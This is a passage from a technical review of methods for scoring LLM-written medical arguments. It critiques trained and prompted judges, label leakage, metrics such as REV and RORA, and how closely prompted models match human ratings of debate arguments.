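| Claims | LLM-trained | 17.0 | 5.2 | 11.6 | 38.1 | 1 of 16 |
| Trials | Baseline | 60.3 | 62.3 | 60.8 | not used | 7 of 12 |
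| Trials | Expert-trained | 65.1 | 64.6 | 60.6 | not used | 6 of 12 |
| Trials | LLM-trained | 54.3 | 61.1 | 56.2 | not used | 5 of 12 |

For both trained judges, exam scores with even the weakest source of arguments are at least 25 points above those with the best control case, or about 30 questions. The judges use something in the arguments that an unrelated medical text or a passage on the same subject does not provide.

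The label-only scores are surprisingly low, barely above those for no argument. They would be evidence against label leakage if the label was the wording of the correct option, since a judge that copied the answer should then do well. But the paper doesn't specify whether the label was the wording or only the option's number, which would not resemble what an argument gives away.

The researchers write that all three judges ranked arguments first and control cases last on claims, but in their detailed scores only the baseline judge put every control case below every argument, and by less than one question. The expert-trained judge scored 56.5% with retrieved passages, a control case, and 53.1% with gold arguments. The LLM-trained judge scored 38.1% and 25.9%. Passages beat gold arguments in all three runs of the expert-trained judge and in eight of the nine runs of the LLM-trained judge, with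 a tie in the ninth. In one training mixture, passages also beat GPT-4o's arguments.

The very low scores of the other control cases on claims probably come mostly from judges answering "not enough evidence", rather than from recognizing bad arguments. More than half the claims in HealthFC have this label, so a judge trained on them learns to give it often. The researchers removed those claims from the test, so this answer is always wrong there, and a judge that gives it whenever the input is unfamiliar will score close to zero. This would explain how the expert-trained judge could score 0.7% when its input included the correct label, while random guessing among three answers would score about 33%.

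The same tendency may explain the LLM-trained judge's low score for gold. A cautious argument, like the one about blue light, could lead it to answer "not enough evidence". Its ranking on claims would then partly reflect how decisively each source writes, and that ranking would match the physicians' if they also liked decisive arguments. The researchers could test this by scoring the judges on the removed claims, where caution is correct.

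All the judges failed on trials. The LLM-trained judge did best when given only the label, and the expert-trained judge did better with no argument than with the lines any generator selected. The researchers call the LLM-trained judge the most resilient here, but it put five of twelve pairs in the wrong order. The expert-trained judge got six wrong, which is the average for a random ranking.

The researchers conclude that control cases often misled the baseline and expert-trained judges, but that the LLM-trained judge filtered them out. The scores don't support this contrast, because the two trained judges made the same number of errors on exams and on claims, and differed by one pair on trials.

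### From expert text to machine text and back

Each trained judge also evaluated the other's kind of argument, so the scores give some evidence of how well a judge performs when the source of the arguments changes.

| Task | Expert-trained, reading machine text | LLM-trained, reading machine text | Expert-trained, reading gold | LLM-trained, reading gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam | 71.2 | 70.3 | 77.6 | 72.6 |
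| Claims | 60.5 | 44.4 | 53.1 | 25.9 |
| Trials | 62.1 | 57.8 | 67.6 | 57.3 |

The figures for machine text are averages over the three generators. Training on expert arguments did not prevent a judge from using machine-written ones. On all three tasks, the expert-trained judge answered at least as well with machine-written arguments as the judge trained on such arguments did. On exams, it did better with GPT-4o's arguments than with the gold arguments it was trained on.

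The reverse change lowered scores more. With gold arguments, the LLM-trained judge scored 5 points below the expert-trained judge on exams, 10 below on trials and 27 below on claims. The gap on exams is about six questions and may be partly luck. The gap on claims is too large to be luck, but the style of the text may not be the cause, because the LLM-trained judge was also 16 points worse on machine-written arguments, the kind it was trained on. Errors in its training arguments may have made it more likely to answer "not enough evidence".

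Familiarity alone does not explain why gold arguments came last on claims. The expert-trained judge scored lowest with gold arguments even though it had trained on them. The baseline judge, which had trained on no arguments, also scored lowest with them, but by a margin of less than two questions.

Most people would use such a judge to rank models released after its training, and none of these results test that. The LLM-trained judge had trained on all the generators it ranked, but the expert-trained judge had trained on none of them, so its results are the study's only evidence about unfamiliar generators. Its exam ranking is encouraging because it put GPT-4o well ahead of the other two generators, as the physicians did.

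### Are five items and two experts enough?

The researchers propose a quick test of whether a proxy task suits this kind of evaluation. Two experts rank the arguments for five items, and high agreement between them, measured by alpha, means the task is suitable. The researchers base this on their three tasks. Clinical trials had the lowest alpha, and it was also the task on which physicians found no significant differences and the judges failed the control cases.

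Three tasks are very few to base a general rule on. If alpha had nothing to do with suitability, the lowest value would still fall on the worst task one time in three. The researchers also don't give a threshold, so a team that got an alpha of 0.55 on a new task would not know whether to continue.

Five items are also too few to measure alpha well. If two experts rank four arguments per item without ties, agree perfectly on four items and give opposite orders on the fifth, alpha drops from 1 to about 0.6. If both ranked at random, alpha over five items would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.26. The difference between the exam's 0.72 and the trials' 0.44 is hardly larger than this. With 14 items, the standard deviation falls to about 0.15.

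In the study's work with claims, five items were also enough to reveal a problem but too few to confirm that the task was sound. The first five gave an alpha of 0.61 and drew attention to the "not enough evidence" cases. The researchers needed 14 more items to establish that the experts agreed on the other cases.

A low alpha is still a useful warning, because a judge has little to match if experts cannot agree on an order. A high alpha is weaker evidence, because it measures only whether the experts agree with each other. They agreed well on exams, but the baseline judge's exam ranking was useless. A team with a new task would also need to compare the judge's ranking with the experts' on far more than five items to separate the sources.

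### Comparisons with other methods

The researchers acknowledge that they did not test a prompted judge on the same arguments. They offer some evidence that their judge does not simply favour long texts. OpenBioLLM wrote the longest texts on exams and trials, but the LLM-trained judge did not rank it first on either. Llama 3 wrote the longest texts on claims, and both the judge and the physicians ranked it first. With so few generators, this rules out only a strong preference for length. The judge's input limit may also have put long arguments at a disadvantage by cutting them off.

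*Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the kind of comparison that is missing, between automatic scores of models' medical reasoning and experts' scores. It uses Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. Prompted judges' scores had correlations of 0.68 to 0.87 with experts' scores when the judges had a reference to compare against, and 0.01 to 0.27 when they didn't, which is no better than BLEU and similar measures.

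These correlations cannot be compared with a tau for four sources, but they suggest that a prompted judge without a reference is the baseline worth testing. A prompted judge with a reference may do well, but it needs the expert-written text that synthetic training is meant to avoid. Without a reference, a prompted judge needs no more expert time than the LLM-trained judge and is easier to set up. The case for training a judge would be much stronger if the LLM-trained judge outperformed this baseline on the same 61 exam questions and 39 claims.

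No other team appears to have repeated the comparison with physicians. The closest work is *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* by Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025). They trained four encoders on HealthFC, each time with explanations from one source, and tested them on other claims with explanations from the same source. The explanations were either the human ones or those written by one of four language models, including Llama 3 70B. The team told the language models not to reveal or hint at the label. They tested the encoders with five-fold cross-validation.

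On average, the encoders were 1 to 4 percentage points more accurate with machine-written explanations than with human ones. Llama 3's explanations helped most, which matches the rankings by both the physicians and the LLM-trained judge in the medical study. Dhaini and colleagues did not tune Llama 3, so its lead on claims may not depend on tuning. However, the standard deviations were 3 to 6 points, as large as the differences.

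They also gave the explanations to three general language models without training them. Llama 3's explanations again helped most, but the order of the other three sources differed between the encoders and the language models, and it also changed with the prompt used to write the explanations.

Machine-written explanations lost their advantage on the researchers' second dataset, e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one everyday sentence follows from another. The encoders were 10 to 21 points less accurate with them than with human-written explanations. The researchers suggest that the type of explanation matters, since those in e-SNLI spell out a step of logic and those in HealthFC summarize evidence. Gold arguments may therefore do badly on health claims because of how people wrote the ones in HealthFC.

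## Scoring an explanation by the answers it helps a model reach

Several years before the medical study, researchers were already scoring texts by the answers they help a model reach. They soon ran into label leakage, where a text that only repeats the answer can score higher than one that explains it. Much of the work between 2020 and 2024 tried to fix this. The medical judges may have the same weakness and a related one.

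### ProxyQA

De la Iglesia and colleagues modelled their proxy tasks on *PROXYQA* (Tan and Guo, 2024), a benchmark for long machine-written reports. It uses two kinds of question. A meta-question is a request for a report, such as an account of model parallelism and pipeline parallelism, two ways of spreading a model's training over many processors. Proxy-questions are simple true-or-false questions about points a good report should cover, in this case systems such as GPipe and Megatron. The model writing the report is given only the meta-question.

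Five researchers wrote the 100 meta-questions. Experts then exchanged them, adding and checking proxy-questions until they all agreed the list was complete. The meta-questions had an average of 15.5 proxy-questions each.

The judges, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, read each report and answered its proxy-questions one at a time. They were told to use only the information in the report. Its score was the share of correct answers, averaged over the two judges. Reports from the base version of Llama 2 7B scored 3%, those from GPT-4 Turbo 34%, and those from a version of Bing with web search 39%. Guessing would give about 50% on true-or-false questions, so the judges must have had a way to answer that a report didn't contain the information needed. The very low scores also suggest that the judges mostly followed the instruction, since GPT-4 would have known many of the answers without the report.

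Tan and Guo compared ProxyQA with human judges and with a prompted GPT judge. According to De la Iglesia and colleagues, four models each wrote reports on ten meta-questions, and each kind of judge compared the reports in pairs. ProxyQA's win rates, meaning the share of comparisons each model's reports won, were close to the human ones, while the prompted judge overrated reports by GPT models. ProxyQA's own judges were also GPT models, so a model that overrates reports by related models when it judges them directly may not do so when it answers factual questions about them. The test was small, with only 60 pairs of reports.

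De la Iglesia and colleagues object that ProxyQA needs a lot of expert work and that its developers never ran the judges without a report, which would have shown how much the reports contributed. The two methods also differ in a more basic way. ProxyQA measures how much relevant information a report covers, so a report that contains the answers to the proxy-questions succeeds. In the exam task, the judge answers the same question the argument is about, so an argument can supply the answer without giving any reason for it.

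### When human explanations help a model

Yao, Sen and colleagues (2023), in *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, tested whether human-written explanations help a model answer multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They trained T5, a small language model, on two datasets. On CoS-E, it answered 69.5% of questions correctly without explanations and 87.8% with them. On ECQA, its accuracy rose from 57.2% to 98.9%. When the model had to write an explanation along with its answer, accuracy fell on both datasets.

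Their score, called TREU, is the sum of two gains in accuracy:

$$\text{TREU} = (A_{e,e} - A_{0,0}) + (A_{0,e} - A_{0,0})$$

The first subscript shows whether the model had explanations in training ($e$) or not ($0$), and the second shows the same for the test. The first gain, for a model trained with explanations, was 0.18 on CoS-E and 0.42 on ECQA. The second gain, for a model given them only at test time, was negative on CoS-E and positive on ECQA.

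A model may therefore need training before an argument helps it, which could be why the medical baseline judge did no better on exam questions with arguments than without them. But models trained with explanations did worse without them than models that had never seen any.

The near-perfect result on ECQA may not require any reasoning. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reprints an ECQA item that asks what town is known for disco. The item's explanation states that Rio de Janeiro is known for disco and that each of the other options is not. Yao and colleagues found that increasing the training data beyond a tenth of the full set made little difference. They concluded that training does not teach the model the knowledge in the explanations. The small difference would also be expected if the model only had to learn where in the explanation to look for the answer.

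De la Iglesia and colleagues point out that Yao and colleagues did not compare different explanations or check their score against human preferences. A text can score high because it is useful to a model, even though people may think little of it.

### How a restated answer gets the top score

Two older scores, both from 2020, are the usual points of comparison. Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, give definitions of both. The simpler one is Rationale Quality, which Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues introduced. It is the accuracy with the argument minus the accuracy without it. If $J_0$ is a judge that sees only the question, then

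$$\text{RQ}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i, a_i^g) = y_i\right] - \mathbf{1}\left[J_0(x_i) = y_i\right]\Big)$$

When one judge tests every generator on the same questions, the amount subtracted is the same for all of them, so Rationale Quality ranks the generators exactly as the medical judges' accuracy does.

Suppose $J_0$ answers four of ten exam questions correctly. For each question, generator A writes one sentence consisting of "The best approach is" and the wording of the correct option. Generator B explains what causes the symptoms and why some treatments would fail, but never names the correct option. The judge answers all ten questions correctly with A's arguments and eight with B's. A scores 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6, the highest score possible here, and B scores 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. A ranks higher even though a doctor would learn nothing from its arguments except which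 option it chose.

Peter Hase and colleagues designed Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability, or LAS, to reduce this problem. They train a model to find the answer from the argument alone. If it succeeds, the argument counts as leaking. They then calculate the average gain in accuracy separately for leaking and non-leaking arguments and take the mean of the two:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\bar{d}_{\text{leaking}} + \bar{d}_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

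Here $\bar{d}$ is the average gain in each group. LAS also measures how well the judge predicts the answer that the generator's model gave, whether or not it was correct.

Suppose A leaks the answer on eight questions and writes something useless on the other two. Without arguments, the judge gets three of the eight and one of the two right. With them, it gets all eight and still one of the two. Rationale Quality is (9 − 4)/10 = 0.5, while LAS averages the gains in the two groups, giving ½(5/8 + 0) ≈ 0.31. LAS rewards leaking less than Rationale Quality does, but it still rewards it, and half of the score depends on two questions. If every argument leaks, the second group is empty and LAS is undefined.

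### REV: subtracting a restatement

Chen and colleagues proposed to measure only what an argument adds to a restatement of the answer. For each question, they combine the question and the answer into a plain sentence, such as "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They call this a vacuous rationale, because it gives no reason. They then train two judges. The judge $g'$ reads only the restatement $b$, while $g$ reads both the restatement and the argument $a$. The score for answer $y$ is

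$$\text{REV} = \ln g(y \mid a, b) - \ln g'(y \mid b)$$

If $g'$ gives the answer a probability of 0.5 and $g$ gives it 0.9, REV is ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59. An argument that only repeats the restatement should leave the probability unchanged and score 0. One that points to a different answer should score below 0.

This has an advantage over accuracy, which limits Rationale Quality to −1, 0 or 1 on a single item. Chen and colleagues scored 250 GPT-3 explanations that people had already rated. Rationale Quality was zero for 60% of them, and LAS was zero for 56%. A zero can mean that the explanation was useless or that the judge already knew the answer. In 80% of cases, whether REV was positive matched people's views on whether the explanation supported the answer.

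Crowdworkers also rated four kinds of explanation for 230 ECQA questions. They preferred human-written explanations, followed by those from a model that knew the correct answer, a model that answered before explaining, and a model that explained before answering. REV produced the same order. Rationale Quality and LAS reversed the last two, though REV's scores for these were close, at 0.58 and 0.56.

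REV's baseline is a restatement that contains the answer, so $g'$ may already assign that answer a probability near 1, leaving a good argument almost no room to improve on it. The problem is worst with true-or-false questions, where the wording of a restatement usually makes the answer obvious. To train its judges, REV also needs good human-written explanations, which synthetic data is supposed to replace.

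### RORA: training a judge to ignore the leak

Jiang and colleagues tried to make the judge itself insensitive to leaked answers. One of their questions is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written argument is that he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. Adding "The answer is True" should hardly change the score that a good scoring method gives this argument. Their method, RORA, has three steps.

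1. They train a small model to predict the answer from the argument alone and calculate how much each word contributes to its predictions. Words above a threshold count as leaks. A small model suits this step because it is too weak to follow the reasoning and has to rely on giveaways such as "True".
2. They remove those words and have a second model fill the gaps, once for each possible answer. One copy of the argument may now end in "The answer is True" and another in "The answer is False", while the correct answer attached to both remains "true".
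3. They train the judge on all the copies together and penalize it if it would do better on one copy by treating that copy differently. Words that change from copy to copy become useless to it.

The penalty comes from a technique called invariant risk minimization. If $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the judge's ordinary loss on copy $e$ of the dataset, the judge minimizes

$$\sum_{e}\left(\mathcal{L}^e(J) + \lambda\left\|\nabla_w \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot J)\big|_{w=1}\right\|^2\right)$$

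The number $w$ multiplies the judge's outputs. If a small change in $w$ would reduce the loss on one copy, the judge is not yet the best one for that copy, and the second term grows. The researchers set $\lambda$, the penalty weight, to 10.

Deleting the leaked words would work less well, because a gap can hint at the missing word. In "people did ___ ride horses", for example, that word is probably "not".

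The final score resembles REV, but the comparison is with a judge that sees only the question:

$$\text{RORA}(g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ln p_J(y_i \mid x_i, a_i^g) - \ln p_{J_0}(y_i \mid x_i)\Big)$$

The researchers tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. They compared human-written arguments with three leaky versions of them and with arguments from four language models. People rated only the models' arguments, on a scale from −1 to 3.

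| Argument | RORA | REV | LAS | Rationale Quality | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 | not rated |
| Same facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 | not rated |
| Restatement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 | not rated |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 | not rated |
| GPT-4 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 | 2.69 |
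| GPT-3.5 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 | 2.32 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 | 1.16 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 | 0.39 |

Rationale Quality scores the bare answer almost three times as high as the human-written facts. RORA scores the facts well above the bare answer, and adding the answer to them hardly changes their score. On ECQA, the human-written arguments scored 1.30 on RORA and 1.33 with the answer added, compared with 0.33 for a restatement and 0.03 for the bare answer. All four scored between 0.40 and 0.43 on Rationale Quality.

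The results for real generators are less decisive. RORA ranked the four models in the same order as people did, but so did plain Rationale Quality. LAS reversed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and REV got five of the six pairs wrong. On single arguments, RORA's correlation with human ratings was 0.36, which is better than REV's 0.05 but accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the ratings. The raters judged only whether an argument supported the answer and how much information it added, and were told to ignore factual errors.

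RORA may also miss leaks spread over a whole text. In the disco example, a judge could find the answer by noting which options the explanation rejects, without relying on any single word. RORA also takes more work than the medical method. Jiang and colleagues trained a new judge for each source of arguments, so a new generator would have to write arguments for the training questions too. They also had to choose the threshold and $\lambda$ carefully, since values of $\lambda$ above 100 pushed the scores towards zero.

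### FRAME: should the bare answer come first or last?

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, proposed three requirements, or axioms, for scores that measure how well an argument fits a model's answer:

1. The model's answer itself, used as the argument, should get the highest score, since nothing fits an answer better.
2. The score should stay the same when someone rewords that answer and change when someone alters its meaning.
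3. The score for the answer should not depend on how good the model is at the task.

The first axiom contradicts REV and RORA, which are meant to give a bare answer a low score. The medical study also treats the label-only input as a control case that should rank last. The disagreement is about whether to measure how well a text fits the answer or how much it explains, since a bare answer fits itself perfectly without explaining anything.

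Chan and colleagues tested four scores on three datasets, and none consistently met all three requirements. One score used the model as its own judge, and on both versions of CoS-E, adding the model's answer to the input lowered that judge's agreement with the answer by about 35 points. A score similar to Rationale Quality responded best to changes in meaning but failed the third requirement, because its value for the bare answer differed by 20 to 28 points between questions the model answered correctly and those it got wrong. The same gap was 23 to 33 points for a score similar to LAS.

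The researchers blamed the judges' earlier training on large text collections, which lets them answer from their own knowledge. Judges that started from random weights had gaps of only 2 to 6 points, though they reacted less to changes in meaning on CoS-E. To test the same idea on people, the researchers shifted every letter by one place, so that "hello" became "ifmmp" and five volunteers could not rely on their knowledge of English. Even so, Chan and colleagues concluded that future work should move beyond this kind of score.

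### Does the medical ranking measure reasoning or exam skill?

The third axiom points to a problem with the medical exam task besides leakage. The generators chose which options to argue for, so one that chooses correctly more often will tend to rank higher, even if its reasoning is no better. This is an inference from the study's design, and De la Iglesia and colleagues do not report how often each generator chose correctly.

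Let $c$ be the share of questions on which a generator argues for the correct option. Let $u$ be the judge's accuracy when the argument supports the correct option, and $v$ its accuracy when the argument supports a wrong one. Then

$$\text{score}(g) = c\,u + (1 - c)\,v$$

Suppose two generators argue equally well, with $u$ = 0.85 and $v$ = 0.15 for both, but one answers 90% of questions correctly and the other 70%. Their scores are 0.78 and 0.64. This 14-point gap comes entirely from the difference in accuracy, and it is about as large as GPT-4o's lead over the other two generators with the LLM-trained judge.

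In Chen and colleagues' results, GPT-3 answered 77% of a set of everyday questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA, a Google model, answered 59% correctly and averaged 0.99. REV measures support for whatever answer the model gave, so it did not penalize LaMDA for its mistakes. A score based on correct answers would probably have put GPT-3 ahead.

The trained judges do not seem to copy any answer they are given, since the bare label hardly raised their exam accuracy. But they had not trained on bare labels, and in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, judges that had done so learned to use them. More importantly, a generator's choice of option affects everything it writes. An argument for the correct diagnosis will mention the findings that support it, and these can lead the judge to the right option even if the judge ignores labels.

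The gold arguments are better evidence that exam skill is not the whole explanation. They were written to support the official answers, yet both trained judges did better with GPT-4o's arguments. Something besides the choice of option must have helped, such as clearer reasoning, more context or more leakage. More leakage is quite possible, because the researchers removed explicit statements of the answer from the gold arguments but do not report doing the same for the synthetic ones.

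### Comparing arguments for the same answer

To separate exam skill from reasoning, researchers should compare only arguments that reach the same answer. They could do this with the existing data by recording which option each argument supports, keeping the questions on which all three generators chose the correct one, and ranking the generators again. They would need to recalculate the physicians' ranking on the same questions, since physicians also mark down wrong answers.

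Keeping only the questions that every generator answered correctly would leave few. If each generator were right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, about 61 of the 119 test questions would remain, as would about 31 of the 61 questions that the physicians ranked. The remaining questions would also be easier, so the judge might answer nearly all of them correctly with any argument. Scoring arguments by the probability the judge assigns to the correct answer, as REV and RORA do, would still reveal differences.

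Alternatively, researchers could tell every generator the correct option and ask it to argue for it. Jiang and colleagues did this with their four models, so none of them could gain by choosing better answers. This method keeps every question but tests a slightly different skill, and models sometimes fail to produce the argument. GPT-3.5 was given "true" as the answer to whether the Great Wall of China could connect two American baseball teams, and it replied that it could not explain an inaccurate answer.

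Neither version removes leakage, which needs its own control. An instruction not to reveal the label, like the one Dhaini and colleagues used, only works if the models follow it. Another option is to report separate measures, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations (2026)* does. It measures automatically whether an explanation matches its label, and 12 people separately ranked 120 explanations of 40 claims on helpfulness, coverage and three other criteria. For the medical judges, the most informative experiment would compare arguments for the same correct option, with the option's name removed. If GPT-4o still led and physicians still preferred it, its lead would be much stronger evidence that the judge responds to the reasoning. If the lead disappeared, the original ranking would mostly have measured which models answered the exam questions correctly.

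## How well prompted language models match human judgement of arguments

A prompted judge needs no training arguments or answer key, so a trained judge is worth building only if it ranks arguments better. Two studies have tested prompted judges on arguments at some scale, one with short debate posts and one with whole speeches. Both used general annotators as human raters. Other studies have compared prompted judges with physicians, mostly on answers, summaries and explanations written by language models.

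### Twelve models on short debate arguments

Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, gave 12 open-weight models pairs of arguments on the same topic and asked which argument was better. The models had 7 to 104 billion parameters and could answer only "A", "B" or "Tie". The arguments came from Webis-ArgQuality-20, a public collection of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics from an online debate portal. Most of the arguments are a few sentences long.

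The models compared the arguments on three dimensions:

- Logical quality: are the premises acceptable and relevant, and are they enough to support the conclusion?
- Rhetorical quality: would the argument persuade its audience, for example because it is clear or credible?
- Dialectical quality: does the argument help to resolve the disagreement, for example by answering objections?

The human verdicts came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Only one worker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two workers would have agreed. A judge that matches the workers half the time could be poor or close to the best that such data allow.

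### The Bradley-Terry model

Ocampo and colleagues turned the verdicts into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each argument $d_i$ a positive strength $\gamma_i$ and assumes that $d_i$ beats $d_j$ with probability

$$P(d_i \succ d_j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

Researchers fit the model by finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Suppose people compare arguments A and B three times and prefer A twice. They also compare B and C three times and prefer B twice, but never compare A with C. The best fit makes A twice as strong as B and B twice as strong as C, so the strengths could be 4, 2 and 1, or any other numbers in the same ratios. These strengths give the six verdicts a probability of about 0.022, compared with 0.016 if all three arguments were equally strong.

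The model can then predict the missing comparison. A should beat C with a probability of 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. A win over a strong argument also counts for more than a win over a weak one. The model can therefore rank many arguments without comparing every pair. The 13,952 comparisons in the collection give each argument about 22 opponents on average.

The basic formula has no place for ties. Ocampo and colleagues counted each tie as two comparisons, with one win for each side.

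### How closely the models matched the crowdworkers

The best judge was Llama-70B, from Meta's Llama 3 family, when its prompt included three examples with human verdicts. It agreed with the crowdworker on 52.9% of pairs. The table shows some other results, averaged over the three dimensions. Kendall's tau compares the model's Bradley-Terry ranking with the human one.

| Judge | Examples in the prompt | Same verdict as the crowdworker | Kendall's tau |
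|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | Three | 52.9% | 0.33 |
| Llama-70B | None | 52.3% | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | None | 50.8% | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Three | 49.6% | 0.24 |
| Llama-8B | Three | 46.6% | 0.10 |
| Llama-8B | None | 42.7% | 0.18 |
| Mistral-22B | None | 42.9% | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 26.9% | 0.16 |
| Always "A" | – | 46.9% | 0.08 |
| Random answers | – | 35.8% | −0.01 |

A tau of 0.33 means that Llama-70B ordered about two in three pairs of arguments the same way humans did. It beat a judge that always answers "A" by only six percentage points on single verdicts, but by much more in the ranking.

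The paper reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B, which it calls moderate. This figure is not comparable with kappas from other studies, because the usual formula gives a kappa of exactly 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer, while the paper reports 0.41 to 0.44 for such a judge and 0.29 for random answers. The crowdworkers chose "A" in about 47% of comparisons, "B" in about 40% and a tie in the rest. If Llama-70B used each answer about as often as they did, chance agreement would be about 40%. With an observed agreement of 53%, the usual kappa would then be (0.53 − 0.40) / 0.60, or about 0.2.

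A model's agreement with the crowdworkers on single pairs poorly predicted how well it ranked the arguments. Examples in the prompt raised Llama-8B's agreement but made its ranking worse. Mistral-7B agreed with the crowdworkers less often than random answers would, yet it ranked the arguments better than Llama-8B did with examples. It may have called many ties, which people rarely did, and been right fairly often when it picked a winner. Mistral-22B chose "B" too often, so many of its verdicts were correct by luck, but its ranking was useless.

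No prompt was best for every model. Examples helped Llama-70B slightly, but Qwen2.5-72B did better without them. The examples also need human labels, because the researchers picked pairs on the same topic with the largest gap in human scores, plus one tie. Llama-70B's small gain suggests that a large model can do without examples. In a third prompt, the researchers told the models to consider narrower questions first, such as which argument was clearer. This often lowered agreement with human judgements, perhaps because the models could output only a label and couldn't write out their reasoning.

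The researchers ran each judge three times and took the majority verdict. Most judges gave nearly identical answers each time, and Mistral-7B's verdict on each pair never changed, but this consistency is little evidence that they were right.

### Debate speeches

*Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 models on longer arguments, using 631 opening speeches that averaged 614 words and covered 76 topics. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches. The rest came from six automatic systems, including Project Debater, which IBM built to debate people, and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Some of the systems only joined together arguments that people had written.

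Fifteen people, whom the paper describes as experienced annotators, rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side. The human score is therefore much steadier than a single crowdworker's verdict.

The researchers first took pairs of annotators who had rated many of the same speeches and replaced one of them with a model. Some models agreed with the remaining annotator as well as a person did, and Qwen-72B agreed more closely. Because even these pairs shared few speeches, the researchers also compared each model's scores with the average of all 15 annotators. Larger models generally ranked the speeches more like the annotators did, and models below 7 billion parameters did badly on both tests. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did worse than its general ability would suggest.

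The strongest judges ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores, especially to machine-written speeches. Qwen-72B gave the human debaters an average of about 4, as the annotators did. It gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points below the annotators' average. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong judges are more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's scores smooths out extreme opinions.

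A judge that is harsh towards only some sources can change their order if the sources are close in quality. The sources in these data ranged widely in quality, from GPT-2 to expert debaters, which probably made their order easier to recover. The generators in the medical study were much closer in quality.

Sternlicht and colleagues then asked GPT-4.1 to write 152 speeches of about 600 words, two per topic, and had the best judge from each of five model families score them. All five judges gave GPT-4.1's speeches a higher average score than those of the expert debaters. Some of the judges came from other companies, so a preference for their own family's text cannot fully explain the result.

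No person rated the new speeches, however. The researchers write that models can argue controversial topics more effectively than human experts, but their only evidence is that language models score the new speeches higher. The debaters' speeches are also transcripts of recordings, and spoken language often looks untidy on the page, which could put them at a disadvantage against text a model composed for reading. The researchers analysed the explanations written by one judge, Llama-3.3-70B, and found that GPT-4.1's speeches came out as the most coherent and clear, which fits this concern. Having 15 people rate each of the 152 speeches, for a total of 2,280 ratings, would settle the question.

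### What makes an argument good?

The crowdworkers compared arguments on three dimensions, the annotators rated whole speeches, and the medical judges measure how much an explanation helps a model answer a question. These methods may rank the same arguments differently.

*GRASP* (2026) ranks arguments by how well they survive in a debate, regardless of style. It starts with a table $W$, in which the entry $W_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that argument $i$ contradicts argument $j$. It then computes $D = W^2$, whose entries are

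$$D_{ij} = \sum_k W_{ik}W_{kj}$$

An entry is large when argument $i$ attacks arguments that attack $j$, and so defends $j$. For example, suppose one person argues that school uniforms save families money. A second objects that uniforms cost more than ordinary clothes, and a third replies that the second used prices from one expensive shop. The third argument defends the first. GRASP scores each argument based on these attacks and defences, then adds up the scores on each side.

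People found the side with the higher total more convincing in 49.3% of cases, which is about chance. The correlation between the gap in scores and the gap in convincingness was −0.009. *GRASP* concludes that its scores measure structural robustness, which is different from convincingness. That is plausible, since people can find a side convincing even if it leaves objections unanswered. But a faulty table of contradictions would also produce scores unrelated to human opinion, so the result is better evidence about this scoring method than about arguments.

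Prompted judges may have the opposite problem of treating different qualities as one. In *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature*, three models scored 80 summaries on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. Their scores correlated at 0.87 on average with the experts' scores on the same quality, compared with 0.82 between one expert and the average of the others. But their correlation with the experts' scores on the other qualities was almost as high, at 0.85, so the judges mostly measured whether a summary was good overall.

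This could also explain why Llama-70B did equally well on all three dimensions of debate arguments, with a reported kappa of 0.493 for logic, 0.493 for rhetoric and 0.494 for dialectic. The dimensions might be equally difficult, as Ocampo and colleagues conclude, or the model and the crowdworkers might both have judged the arguments overall, whichever dimension they were asked about. The prompts did not tell the models to ignore the other dimensions. A direct test would be to insert a logical error into a well-written argument and check whether only the logic score falls.

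### Specialists who agree on the winner but not on the cases

*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) offers the closest clinical parallel to ranking medical arguments. It presents a method for explaining why a model predicts that an intensive care patient will die or survive. The method groups related measurements into named concepts, such as worsening kidney injury, while integrated gradients, a standard method, lists the single measurements that most influenced the prediction. For each of 50 patients, Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned each method's output into a short explanation.

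GPT-4o and four specialists with at least ten years of experience each compared the two explanations for every patient. The kappa among the specialists is Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters. The kappa between GPT-4o and the specialists is the average of its kappas with each of the four.

| Question | Specialists' majority: concepts / single measurements / tie | GPT-4o: concepts / single measurements / tie | Kappa among specialists | Kappa, GPT-4o and specialists |
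|---|---|---|---|---|
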